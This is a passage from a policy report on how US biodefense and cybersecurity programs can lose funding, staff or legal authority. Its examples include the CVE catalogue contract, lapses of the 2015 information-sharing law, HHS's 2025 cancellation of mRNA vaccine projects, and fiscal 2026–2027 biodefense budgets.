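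Congress usually doesn't have to approve the cancellation of a defense project, because its appropriations generally fund an account rather than a named contract. An agency that cancels one vaccine project and spends the money on another in the same account may therefore have complied with the appropriation. To protect a particular project, Congress has to name it in law or restrict how the agency can spend the money.

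Grants fund much of the work at universities and state health departments. Federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its program goals or priorities, to the extent the law allows, but agencies and courts disagree about what the law allows. In July 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the Trump administration from using a change in its priorities as grounds for ending billions of dollars in grants (Gillies, 2026, *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*).

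An order to revoke a grant can also come from outside the agency that awarded it. In February 2026, OMB directed the CDC to take back $602 million from California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota, according to KFF Health News' *CDC Ordered To Revoke $602M In 'Woke' Health Funds From Blue States* (2026). The affected programs included HIV prevention in Illinois.

Revoking grants can be an impoundment if the agency doesn't commit the money to something else. GAO found that the National Institutes of Health broke the law in 2025 because it "eliminated obligations entirely by terminating grants it had already awarded" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). A GAO finding doesn't restart a laboratory's work, so recipients still have to go to court.

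Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 made it harder for grantees to contest terminations. In April, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Court indicated that claims for payment under terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, not a district court. In August, it took the same approach to grants from the National Institutes of Health, but left in place a district court's ruling against the policy guidance behind the terminations. A university might therefore have to challenge the policy in one court and seek its money in another, and its researchers could take other jobs before it won.

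Some litigation continued in district courts after these orders. In a suit over the mass termination of foreign aid grants and contracts, a judge in Washington dismissed three claims but let 15 continue, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*.

### How longer-lasting money can make a project less secure

Giving a defense program money that doesn't expire may not protect it, because the agency may be able to redirect the money. ASPR's 2027 request would change some funding from two-year to no-year, apparently in a budget line called Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense. The stated reason is to give ASPR "increased flexibility to modify contracts and reprioritize funding in the future". That budget line would grow from $10 million to $327 million, with much of the emphasis on domestic production and storage of drug ingredients.

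Suppose an agency signs a $100 million vaccine contract with two-year money, then cancels it in the third year with $60 million left. The deadline for new commitments has passed, so the agency generally can't use the $60 million for a new project. No-year money has no such deadline, so the agency could reuse it, and an official who preferred a different project would have less reason to let the first one finish.

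No-year money still has real advantages. A President can't make it expire with a pocket rescission, and the agency doesn't have to rush to sign contracts every September. Flexibility is also useful when a vaccine fails in trials and its remaining money could support a better one. But these advantages belong to the account. A developer that counts on a particular vaccine needs that project to continue, and a healthy account balance is poor evidence that it will. (An advance appropriation, in which Congress approves money for a future fiscal year, is a separate tool.)

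### Lost staff and empty offices

A program can lose its staff while keeping its budget and legal authority. An agency head or the White House can order layoffs, offer buyouts or stop filling vacancies. Federal layoff rules have generally required 60 days' written notice, and employees can appeal. A hiring freeze needs no such notice because nobody loses a job. In February 2026 the administration finalized a policy removing job protections from up to 50,000 federal workers whose jobs it considers policy-related. Before that, only about 4,000 political appointees could be fired at will.

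The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of 2025. Around 600 of them took a buyout, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In June 2026, the Homeland Security secretary said CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. The White House announced in late November that the agency had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more. But CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures from a hearing that month cited in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

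Impoundment law gives staff limited protection. GAO found no violation when the Department of Homeland Security cut staff at three oversight offices in 2025, but it found one when the Institute of Museum and Library Services reduced its functions. Whether a staff cut is legal can therefore depend on what happens to the money and to the duties Congress assigned.

Congress can protect staff more directly by attaching conditions to appropriations. In October 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily halted office closures and forced relocations at the Department of Agriculture because they probably violated Congress's limits on spending for reorganization. But those limits were due to expire with the stopgap funding on December 11 (RedState, *USDA Overhaul Put on Hold As Judge Sides With Congress*, 2026).

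A President can also leave a legally required office empty, as happened with the White House pandemic office in 2025, and doesn't have to announce it. Congress can hold hearings, withhold other money or refuse to confirm nominees, but it can't choose the staff itself. A court can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires if someone can show that the failure to take it harmed them. That harm is hard to show when what's missing is advice about a future pandemic, and the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the President personally.

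### The vulnerability catalogue and its contract

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number. A security team can use the number to check whether a warning, a software update and a scan result all concern the same flaw. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs the catalogue under a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

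In April 2025, MITRE warned in a letter that its contract to run the CVE vulnerability database would end that Wednesday. It expected a break in service to weaken national vulnerability databases, critical infrastructure and responses to cyberattacks, according to Tweakers' *Beheer van CVE-bugs komt in gevaar door verlopen contract met Mitre Corporation*. Officials had not publicly explained why they hadn't renewed the contract. After about a day of outcry, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it for 11 months, according to Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding*. If CISA had done nothing, the funding would have stopped without a termination notice or a vote in Congress.

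CISA later said it would keep funding MITRE beyond those 11 months. But even the program's board couldn't see the terms of the new contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*, so outsiders couldn't tell when the next deadline would come or what the government could cancel.

In June 2026, lawmakers planned an amendment to the annual defense policy bill that would write CISA's role in the CVE program into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could limit the program's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Their concern is reasonable because the catalogue is changing quickly. It had published more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026, and AI tools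 were helping researchers find flaws faster (ITPro, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*).

CISA published its own plan for better records that month. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were skeptical, partly because the agency hadn't released the baseline measurements needed to judge progress. The plan also sets no deadlines. A law making CISA responsible for the catalogue would be stronger than a plan that CISA can change by itself, but the program would still need an appropriation and a working contract.

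### The information-sharing law and its expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 works mainly by giving legal protection, rather than funding, to companies that share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It protects them from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims, and they keep trade secret protection for what they share. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) also lists an exemption from public records laws. Without these protections, a company's lawyers may tell it not to disclose an attack that is about to hit its competitors.

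Congress gave the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025. A government shutdown began the next day, and the law lapsed for about six weeks. On November 12, Congress extended it to January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed a renewal on February 3, which ran through September 30. The renewal applied retroactively (Brown, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026) and changed only the expiry date (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*, 2026). In September, a continuing resolution moved that date to December 11.

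The first lapse seems to have done limited practical harm, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies may have expected Congress to renew the law, and short lapses probably don't change established habits much. A longer lapse could do more harm. Retroactive renewal can protect companies that shared information during the gap, but it comes too late for victims who could have been warned about attacks if cautious companies had shared what they knew.

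The cyber information sharing law has broad support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, has held up a long-term renewal while seeking changes to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Although Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, has little to do with speech, industry groups say another lapse in the law would endanger it too.

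The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision. But the Senate version stalled in July after a vote to begin debate failed 50–46, partly because of military action involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). As of November 23, the law was still due to expire on December 11, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Since its original ten-year term ended, the law has been extended three times, for about eleven weeks, eight months and ten weeks.

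### The routes compared

The table compares the usual course of each route. Particular statutes, contracts and grants can add notice requirements or other protections.

| Route | Who decides | Speed and notice | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower appropriation | Congress and the President | Months of public debate; usually takes effect with the new fiscal year | Needs a new appropriation; courts can't supply the money |
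| Expired authorization | Congress, by not acting | Immediate on a known date if legal powers or protections expire; often little effect if only the authorization of funding expires | Congress can renew it quickly if it agrees, sometimes retroactively |
| Deferral or ordinary rescission proposal | President and OMB; Congress decides on permanent cancellation | Withholding starts at once, with a message to Congress | Money returns when the legal period ends, unless Congress cancels it |
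| Pocket rescission | President and OMB | Days or weeks; Congress gets notice but little time to act | Difficult after expiry; courts have not settled who can sue |
| Contract ended for convenience or reduced in scope | Agency officials | Can be same-day, by written notice | The agency can sign a new contract; courts mostly award money |
| Contract option not used | Agency officials, by not acting | Immediate when the current period ends | Easy before the deadline; harder once staff leave |
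| Grant revoked | Agency officials, sometimes on White House orders | Often days, by notice to the recipient | Courts have blocked some terminations, but payment may require a separate case |
| Staff dismissed or not replaced | Agency leaders and the White House | Often 60 days for layoffs; no notice needed for unfilled vacancies | Slow, because recruitment, clearance and training take time |
| Required office left empty | President or agency head | Gradual or immediate, with no announcement needed | A new leader can start hiring; courts and Congress have weak means of forcing it |

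## The cancellation of mRNA vaccine projects

In 2025, HHS began winding down BARDA's development of mRNA vaccines through contract decisions that needed no vote in Congress. These vaccines matter to someone judging an AI release because they are probably the quickest kind to make against a pathogen that nobody has prepared for.

### What the mRNA platform speeds up

Most older vaccines contain a weakened or killed pathogen, or a protein from one. An mRNA vaccine instead contains messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that cells use as instructions for building proteins. The vaccine's mRNA encodes one of the pathogen's proteins, usually one on its surface. After the injection, some of the person's cells make the protein for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognize it.

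The manufacturer starts with a DNA template for the chosen protein. Enzymes copy the template into mRNA in a tank, without living cells. The manufacturer then purifies the mRNA, mixes it with fats that form tiny protective particles around it, tests it and fills it into vials. People call mRNA a platform because the manufacturer can make a vaccine against a different virus by changing the template and keeping most of the process, including the enzymes, the fats and the equipment.

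Older flu vaccines take longer to make than mRNA vaccines because manufacturers grow them in chicken eggs or in tanks of living cells. Rick Bright, a former BARDA director, says production can take 10 months from the time scientists know a new variant's genetic sequence, according to KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*. Scientists can design an mRNA vaccine in hours or days, the television station KIVI reports. A bird flu pandemic could also reduce the egg supply by killing billions of chickens. The United States and Britain have stockpiled enough H5N1 bird flu vaccine for several million people, according to Qubit's *Hamarosan érkezhet egy mRNS-vakcina, ami véd a H5N1 madárinfluenza ellen* (2026), but manufacturers can't easily speed up its egg-based production.

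The platform doesn't help much with the later steps. Researchers still have to recruit volunteers, wait for their immune systems to respond and watch for side effects. Factories have to fill vials, and health workers have to deliver the doses, often frozen, and give the injections. Moderna gave the first volunteer a dose of its COVID-19 vaccine about two months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but the FDA didn't authorize the vaccine until December. Even that pace took a lot of public money. BARDA's award for developing the vaccine eventually reached a maximum of about $1.8 billion and helped pay for a trial with 30,000 participants.

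Scientists also have to know which protein the vaccine should target. They knew this for COVID-19 partly because they had studied related coronaviruses for years. Decades of work on HIV haven't produced an effective vaccine by any method. A developer that counts on mRNA vaccines against an unfamiliar pathogen is therefore assuming that the pathogen resembles one researchers already understand.

### The Moderna award

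Moderna's pandemic flu project was the first large one to be cancelled. BARDA awarded the company up to $176 million in June 2024 for late-stage development of a vaccine against H5 influenza, the family of bird flu viruses that includes H5N1. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BARDA added up to $590 million, partly for trials against as many as five more subtypes of pandemic flu. The agreement also gave the government the right to buy doses before a pandemic.

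By late February, Trump administration officials were reconsidering the larger award as part of a review of spending on mRNA vaccines, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Weighs Pulling Funds for Moderna Bird Flu Vaccine* (2025). HHS notified Moderna on May 28 that it was canceling the funding, which Fortune (2025) put at $766 million. Moderna disclosed the cancellation in the same announcement as good early results for the vaccine, as CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines* noted. Nearly 98% of the about 300 healthy adults who took part reached antibody levels considered protective.

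The $766 million was a ceiling, and the government had spent very little of it. Moderna (2025) told investors that its revenue under the agreement was "immaterial" as of June 30, a month after the cancellation. Its annual report lists $34 million of BARDA revenue in 2024 and $9 million in 2025, including revenue from the older COVID-19 contract. Even if all of that had been for pandemic flu, the company would have earned less than 6% of the award. Government payments may differ somewhat from recorded revenue, but most of what HHS canceled was clearly future work.

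### The 22 projects

On August 5, 2025, HHS announced a wider withdrawal affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said BARDA was "terminating 22 mRNA vaccine development investments", but the HHS notice describes several different actions.

| Action | Organizations named in the notice |
|---|---|
| Ended contracts | Emory University, Tiba Biotech |
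| Removed mRNA work from contracts that otherwise continued | Luminary Labs, ModeX, Seqirus |
| Rejected proposals or canceled solicitations before any award | Pfizer, Sanofi Pasteur, CSL Seqirus, Gritstone and others |
| Restructured joint projects with the Defense Department | AAHI, AstraZeneca, HDT Bio, Moderna with the University of Texas Medical Branch |
| Let final-stage contracts finish | Arcturus and Amplitude, given as examples |

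Only two of the named organizations had their contracts ended outright. Pfizer and the others in the third row lost money they had hoped to get, which reduces future defenses but didn't force any laboratory to stop work already under contract. The notice doesn't break down the $500 million, so the figure doesn't show how much active research ended. Adding it to Moderna's $766 million wouldn't give the total money taken away, because much of both sums was money the government might have spent later.

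HHS also said it would start no new mRNA projects under BARDA and told the manager of BARDA's investment fund to stop buying shares in mRNA vaccine companies. These two decisions may matter more than the individual cancellations. A company whose mRNA vaccine for an obscure virus had promising early results could no longer expect BARDA to help with the expensive later stages of development. HHS said its other uses of mRNA were unaffected. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* reports that Drew Weissman, a vaccine researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed this and said the government was cutting mRNA research for all purposes.

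At least one vaccine that doesn't use mRNA also lost support that day. BARDA partly terminated a trial of a COVID-19 vaccine pill made by Vaxart, a small California company, and the trial enrolled about half the planned participants. In June 2026, Vaxart (2026) announced a contract change that released about $29 million to finish the trial and analyze its data, but cut the total available by about $116 million, to $345 million. The company expects one-year results from its main group of 5,085 people in the first half of 2027. BARDA will still get useful data, although halving a trial typically widens the margin of error by about 40%.

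### The department's reasons and the evidence

Kennedy defended the August decision on scientific grounds, saying the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He said HHS would move the money to "safer, broader vaccine platforms" that keep working as viruses mutate. For the Moderna award, HHS had called mRNA "under-tested" (Deseret News, 2025), and a spokesman cited adverse events from COVID-19 vaccines.

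The claim about protection is strongest for COVID-19 infection, because the mRNA vaccines' protection against catching the virus fades within months and newer variants escape some of it. Protection against severe illness has held up better. In the placebo group of Moderna's original trial, 30 people developed severe COVID-19 and one died, while side effects from the vaccine were rare and temporary, according to KFF Health News. Madad's *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* also cites protection against severe disease and death, along with an estimate that vaccination prevented 20 million deaths in its first year. That estimate covers all COVID-19 vaccines, including the many that don't use mRNA, so it overstates the effect of the mRNA vaccines alone.

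Protection against severe disease and protection against infection would both matter in an attack. A vaccine that protects well only against severe disease can greatly reduce deaths among vaccinated people, but it does less to slow the spread of the virus, so the outbreak can continue and people who can't get a dose remain exposed. Kennedy's criticism is a reason to expect less from mRNA vaccines in containing an epidemic, but it doesn't show that they would fail to prevent deaths.

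For influenza, a large trial contradicts Kennedy more directly. Moderna compared its seasonal mRNA vaccine with a standard flu shot in 40,805 adults aged 50 and over, across 11 countries. The mRNA group had a 26.6% lower risk of confirmed flu-like illness than the standard-shot group, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FDA approves first mRNA flu vaccine for adults 50 and older*. Moderna released this result in June 2025, before Kennedy's announcement.

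The trial is good evidence against the claim that mRNA does poorly against flu. It compared an mRNA vaccine directly with an existing one, which is the relevant comparison because Kennedy was defending a move away from mRNA toward other vaccines. The trial covered only one flu season, and the FDA saw remaining uncertainty about protection against one of the strains. Side effects were also more common than with the older vaccines, although they were mostly mild to moderate and lasted a median of two days.

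The safety argument is weak too. A study of 2.5 million people who had received Pfizer's vaccine, cited by KFF Health News, found about 2 cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) per 100,000. COVID-19 causes 10 to 105 cases per 100,000. The comparison favors the vaccine less for young men, whose risk from it is higher than average, and for anyone unlikely to catch the virus. Calling the technology "under-tested" was also hard to defend, since hundreds of millions of people had already received mRNA vaccines. The description was fairer for the H5 vaccine, which only a few hundred people had received, but HHS was canceling the money for its larger trials.

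Kennedy's preferred alternative, a whole-virus vaccine, exposes the immune system to many of the virus's proteins, and some of these may change less than the surface protein that an mRNA vaccine usually targets. If this gave broad protection, people could get it before anyone knew which strain would cause the next pandemic. The administration put $500 million into vaccines made from inactivated viruses. KFF Health News says manufacturers had largely abandoned this approach by the 1980s after it caused seizures in children. It is also slow in an emergency because manufacturers have to grow the virus first. Even a successful broad flu vaccine wouldn't help against an unrelated pathogen.

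Two officials from President Trump's first term criticized the August decision. Bright, who had run BARDA, said the agency had invested in mRNA because it could deliver vaccines in record time. Jerome Adams, the former surgeon general, said the decision was "going to cost lives", as reported in BioPharm International's *Reaction and Fallout as HHS ‘Winds Down’ mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025).

### The FDA's reversal on Moderna's flu vaccine

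In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for its seasonal flu vaccine. Vinay Prasad, who then ran the agency's vaccine center, objected that the control group had not received the best available care. Moderna replied that the FDA had earlier approved the trial plans, according to BioSpace's *Moderna’s flu shot crosses FDA finish line, bouncing back from regulatory roadblock*. Prasad's objection had some basis for people 65 and over, because US health officials recommend stronger flu shots for them. It was less convincing for people in their fifties. Companies that spend years on a trial also need to be able to rely on what the regulator told them at the start.

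The FDA reversed its decision within about two weeks and accepted a revised application. Moderna had split the application by age, according to slides the FDA posted for an advisory meeting in June. The company sought ordinary approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval, which requires a further study to confirm the benefit, for those 65 and over. The panel of outside experts unanimously supported the vaccine, and the FDA approved it on August 5, exactly a year after Kennedy's announcement (Haulund, Dillinger and Tirrell, 2026, *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine*).

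The approval shows that the administration's hostility to mRNA didn't keep a product with good trial data off the market. But by then, Prasad and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, had both been forced out after disputes that included this application, according to KSL's *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna*. Future FDA leaders could be less receptive again.

The approval also came too late for most of the 2026 season's contracts, and analysts didn't expect substantial revenue until the second half of 2027. *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (Pecci, 2026) adds that public skepticism about mRNA may limit demand. Demand for a seasonal vaccine matters for biodefense because sales help pay for the staff and factories a company would use in a pandemic.

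### Replacement money and private investment

In December 2025, CEPI, an international partnership that funds vaccines against epidemic threats, agreed to pay up to $54.3 million for a Phase 3 trial of Moderna's H5 vaccine. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval. Bloomberg's *Moderna Gets Bird Flu Shot Funding After HHS Ends Contract* (2025) called the deal a sign of how outside groups could help fill the gap left by federal cuts.

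CEPI's funding is about 7% of the canceled HHS award, but it pays for much less. The HHS award would have covered more flu subtypes and given the government the right to buy doses. In return for CEPI's funding, Moderna agreed that in a flu pandemic it would set aside 20% of its production capacity for this vaccine to supply low- and middle-income countries (CEPI, 2025). That should help contain an outbreak in places with weaker health systems. The United States could still try to buy doses from the other 80%, but without the advance right that HHS had negotiated.

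The trial began in April 2026, and Moderna (2026) said it would enroll about 4,000 adults in the United States and Britain. About three quarters will be in Britain, where the main phase is due to finish in January 2027, according to Ta Nea's *Παγκόσμια δοκιμή για το πρώτο mRNA εμβόλιο πανδημικής γρίπης των πτηνών* (2026). Because H5N1 isn't spreading among people, the researchers will measure antibodies and safety instead of counting who falls ill. Moderna also plans to use its seasonal flu trial to support an application for the H5 vaccine, so evidence for one mRNA vaccine can reduce the work for another.

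Private investors mostly fund vaccines that have a regular market. In 2024, the investment firm Blackstone agreed to put up to $750 million into Moderna's seasonal flu program in exchange for royalties and payments tied to sales. That is nearly as much as HHS had offered for pandemic flu. Blackstone can expect a return because people get flu shots every autumn, but it would have no comparable reason to fund a pandemic vaccine, which is bought mainly by governments and might never be used.

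Researchers who depend on this funding see little sign that companies are replacing it. Weissman told Undark that the private contribution was "very minor". Jeff Coller, an RNA researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said investors were becoming more cautious, partly because the federal withdrawal made the technology look politically risky. Neither gave figures for the change in investment.

In January 2026, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company didn't expect to invest in new Phase 3 vaccine trials in the foreseeable future, and he blamed growing opposition to vaccines among US officials. Moderna's research spending had fallen 31% in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Moderna R&D spend shrunk 31% in 2025 amid major pipeline reorg*. Federal policy is probably only part of the explanation for these cutbacks, because Moderna's product sales were falling before the cancellations,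 from $6.7 billion in 2023 to $3.1 billion in 2024. They fell again to $1.8 billion in 2025. The H5 trial went ahead three months after Bancel's statement because CEPI was helping to pay for it.

BARDA continued to fund other countermeasures. In August 2026 it added $50 million to a competition for antiviral drugs, bringing the total to $150 million, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). Emory, which had lost an mRNA contract a year earlier, was one of nine winners. The competition seeks drugs that work against whole families of viruses, which could help against an unfamiliar member of a known family. But the winners are still looking for promising compounds, so approved drugs are probably years away, and the competition doesn't replace any of the canceled vaccines.

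The government also kept a way to buy existing mRNA vaccines. Contract records showed two CDC agreements with Pfizer, worth up to about $1.24 billion, for COVID-19 vaccines in fiscal 2026 and 2027. Kennedy said in June 2026 that the government had bought nothing under them for the coming season and hadn't decided whether it would, according to *HHS Says No Decision on COVID Vaccine Deal With Pfizer*, an article from tdefender, an outlet hostile to COVID-19 vaccines. These agreements let the government order quickly, but they don't give Pfizer a dependable customer or pay for vaccines against new threats.

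### What the United States lost

The cancellations left the basic technology in place. Scientists still know how to make mRNA vaccines, Moderna and Pfizer still sell them, and teams in other countries are developing their own. The recorded value of Moderna's US buildings and equipment fell only about 4% in 2025, from $1.53 billion to $1.47 billion. The company also earned $80 million that year from governments that pay it to keep mRNA factories ready. Nothing in Moderna's accounts suggests that it dismantled its American plants, though they don't show how many trained people work on each production line.

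The losses were greater for particular vaccines. CEPI agreed to sponsor the H5 candidate, but its deal doesn't cover the other flu subtypes in the HHS award. Some of the smaller projects may have stopped before producing results that another company could use. If a related virus appeared, researchers would have to do some of the missing work during the outbreak, such as finding a suitable dose.

The cancellations also reduced expected government demand. A company that has a purchase agreement can reserve materials and plan production before a pandemic begins. Without one, it has to negotiate during the emergency, when other countries also want doses. After seeing HHS cancel a large award within months, companies may demand better terms or decline to work on a vaccine with no other buyer, even if a later administration restores the funding.

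It is hard to estimate how much later a vaccine would now arrive. Bright's estimate of 10 months is for egg- and cell-based production. BioSpace reported that CEPI's chief executive said mRNA could "shave months off the response time". Both men were comparing technologies, so neither estimate measures the delay caused by the cancellations. The government could still order an mRNA vaccine in an emergency.

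The H5 vaccine's trial dates give a rough indication of the delay. When HHS announced the first award in July 2024, Phase 3 trials looked possible in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *HHS awards Moderna $176 million to develop mRNA H5 avian flu vaccine*. The trial began in late April 2026, about 4 to 16 months later than a 2025 start. Some of the delay may have had causes other than the cancellation, and a late trial delays a pandemic response only if the pandemic arrives before the trial would have finished.

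For a completely unfamiliar pathogen, losing particular vaccine candidates matters less, because nobody would have had a finished vaccine for it anyway. The response would depend on how quickly the government paid for trials and production, and on whether the FDA accepted the evidence. Moderna and Pfizer could probably design a vaccine about as fast as in 2020, but would have less reason to start large-scale production without a signed federal order.

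## Biodefense staff, agencies and budgets since 2025

Beyond the mRNA cancellations, the White House asked for much deeper cuts to federal biodefense in fiscal 2026 than Congress accepted, and most of the main programs ended up with about as much money as before. Staffing and coordination suffered more than funding. The White House lost most of its biosecurity specialists, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) almost a fifth of its workforce, and the government's main infectious disease research institute said it was turning away from biodefense.

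News reports about "cuts" can refer to a President's proposal, an enacted budget, money an agency never spent, or work that stopped. These don't always happen together. For fiscal 2026, for example, Congress raised BARDA's budget by about 3%, a few months after BARDA started winding down its mRNA vaccine work.

The federal bodies involved in biodefense employed tens of thousands of people in 2024 and had more than $20 billion a year, according to Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025 (*Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, August 2026). The council also complained that reorganizations had made the budget harder to follow, so the fall could partly reflect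 programs moving between accounts.

### Proposed and enacted budgets

The table shows the main programs' budgets in millions of dollars, by fiscal year. The CDC figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). Most of the others come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). The 2026 requests for BARDA and the stockpile come from ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026).

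| Program | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | House committee's 2027 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC core public health programs | 9,248 | 9,248 | — | 9,227 | 5,485 (not comparable) | About 8,160 |
| CDC preparedness and response, including grants to states | 938 | 938 | — | 913 | — | — |
| BARDA advanced development | 1,015 | 1,015 | — | 1,050 | 760 | — |
| BARDA advanced development, Project BioShield and pandemic flu combined | — | 2,148 | 1,783 | 2,208 | 1,793 | Increase for BioShield |
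| Strategic National Stockpile | — | 980 | 750 | 1,000 | About 1,000 | Increase |
| Hospital Preparedness Program grants | — | 240 | 0 | 240 | 0 | Cut of 237 |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. The 2027 requests for BARDA and the stockpile include salaries that the administration wants to move to a separate budget line. Leaving them out would make BARDA's proposed cut look like $396 million instead of $290 million.

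The administration wanted to cut ASPR, which contains BARDA and the stockpile, by 22% in fiscal 2026, from $3.63 billion to $2.83 billion. Congress raised ASPR's budget to $3.69 billion, more than either the House or the Senate had proposed. For 2027, the administration asked for a smaller overall cut of about 10%, but its request for BARDA's three main budget lines was almost the same as the one Congress had just rejected. One of those lines, Project BioShield, pays for the last stages of development and the first purchases of countermeasures that have few other buyers.

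The hospital grants are the most exposed program in the table. The administration has twice asked Congress to end them, and ASPR says states "can continue supporting these activities with their resources". AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that related activities would move to the CDC's preparedness grants. Neither source identifies new money to replace the $240 million. States would therefore have to pay more themselves or plan less for handling a surge of patients, the part of the response that a mass-casualty attack would strain first.

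Congress cut the CDC's core budget by $21 million in 2026, leaving it almost flat. The core budget excludes large programs such as Vaccines for Children, whose costs depend on how many people use them. Funding rose slightly for emerging infectious diseases, from $760 million to $781 million, and for surveillance and related scientific services, while preparedness lost $25 million. The core budget has been roughly level since 2023, so after inflation the CDC can buy less with it.

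The 2027 request would cut the CDC's budget by about 18% on a comparable basis, though the Congressional Research Service warns that this figure doesn't fully capture reductions in programs that would move to a proposed new agency, the Administration for a Healthy America. Moving those programs accounts for much of the unadjusted drop of more than 40%. The request would also abolish the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which supplied $1.4 billion of the CDC's core budget in 2026. The 2026 request included a similar reorganization and $410 million for the CDC's work on medical countermeasures, which was 4% to 7% below 2025, depending on which of two figures in ASPR's plan is right.

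The House committee's bill for 2027 would cut the CDC by $1.04 billion, according to the Clinical Research Forum, but the House Appropriations Committee says it adds $184 million for CDC programs that prepare for and respond to health threats. Sureka, in *House Appropriations Committee advances FY27 labor, health and education spending bill*, also reports $105 million more for ASPR's medical countermeasures. R&D World lists chronic disease, gun violence and HIV prevention among the programs the bill cuts. Those cuts could weaken local health departments' response to an outbreak, because staff who trace HIV contacts or run clinics can help with other diseases. According to NACCHO, which represents local health officials, the bill doesn't follow the administration's plan to restructure the federal health department.

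None of these 2027 figures is law. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its final group of spending bills on November 16, which included the health bill, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). By November 30, Congress hadn't enacted any of the year's 12 regular spending bills, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A continuing resolution was still in force until December 11. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and some of them want another short extension so they can negotiate the final numbers.

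### Spending and canceled grants

There is much less evidence on actual spending than on budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's CDC figures don't cover what the agency later committed or paid. ASPR's *Operating Plan for FY 2026* (2026) is based on the full $3.69 billion that Congress provided, so the agency at least planned on having all of it. A June 2026 record from the Office of Management and Budget (2026) shows that $127 million of BARDA's two-year money from fiscal 2025 was still available in the second year, but not whether BARDA committed it.

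Canceled grants are the clearest sign of a gap between appropriations and working programs. By May 13, 2026, HHS had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis of department data. That equals more than 60% of the CDC's annual core budget, but the comparison overstates the annual loss because many grants run for several years and some of these may have used temporary COVID-19 money. The total also covers all public health work, not just biodefense. Still, a state health department that loses a grant may have to dismiss staff even if Congress gives the CDC the same amount the next year.

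Congress responded in the 2026 appropriations law by making the amounts it lists for more than 160 CDC programs legally binding. In earlier years, it listed those amounts in an accompanying statement that agencies were expected, but not legally required, to follow. The 2026 law also requires HHS to give the appropriations committees at least three days' notice, with a short reason, before ending a grant. The binding amounts are the stronger protection because they make it harder for the CDC to underfund one program to pay for another. Three days gives a committee time to object, but probably not enough time to save the jobs of a laboratory's staff. Like other spending conditions, these provisions normally expire with the appropriations law.

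### Assessed need

In July 2026, ASPR published a joint estimate with the CDC, the FDA and NIH that developing, buying and maintaining medical countermeasures would cost $66.9 billion over fiscal 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level of the 2026 request, the four agencies would be $33.5 billion short. BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of that gap and the stockpile for $4.2 billion.

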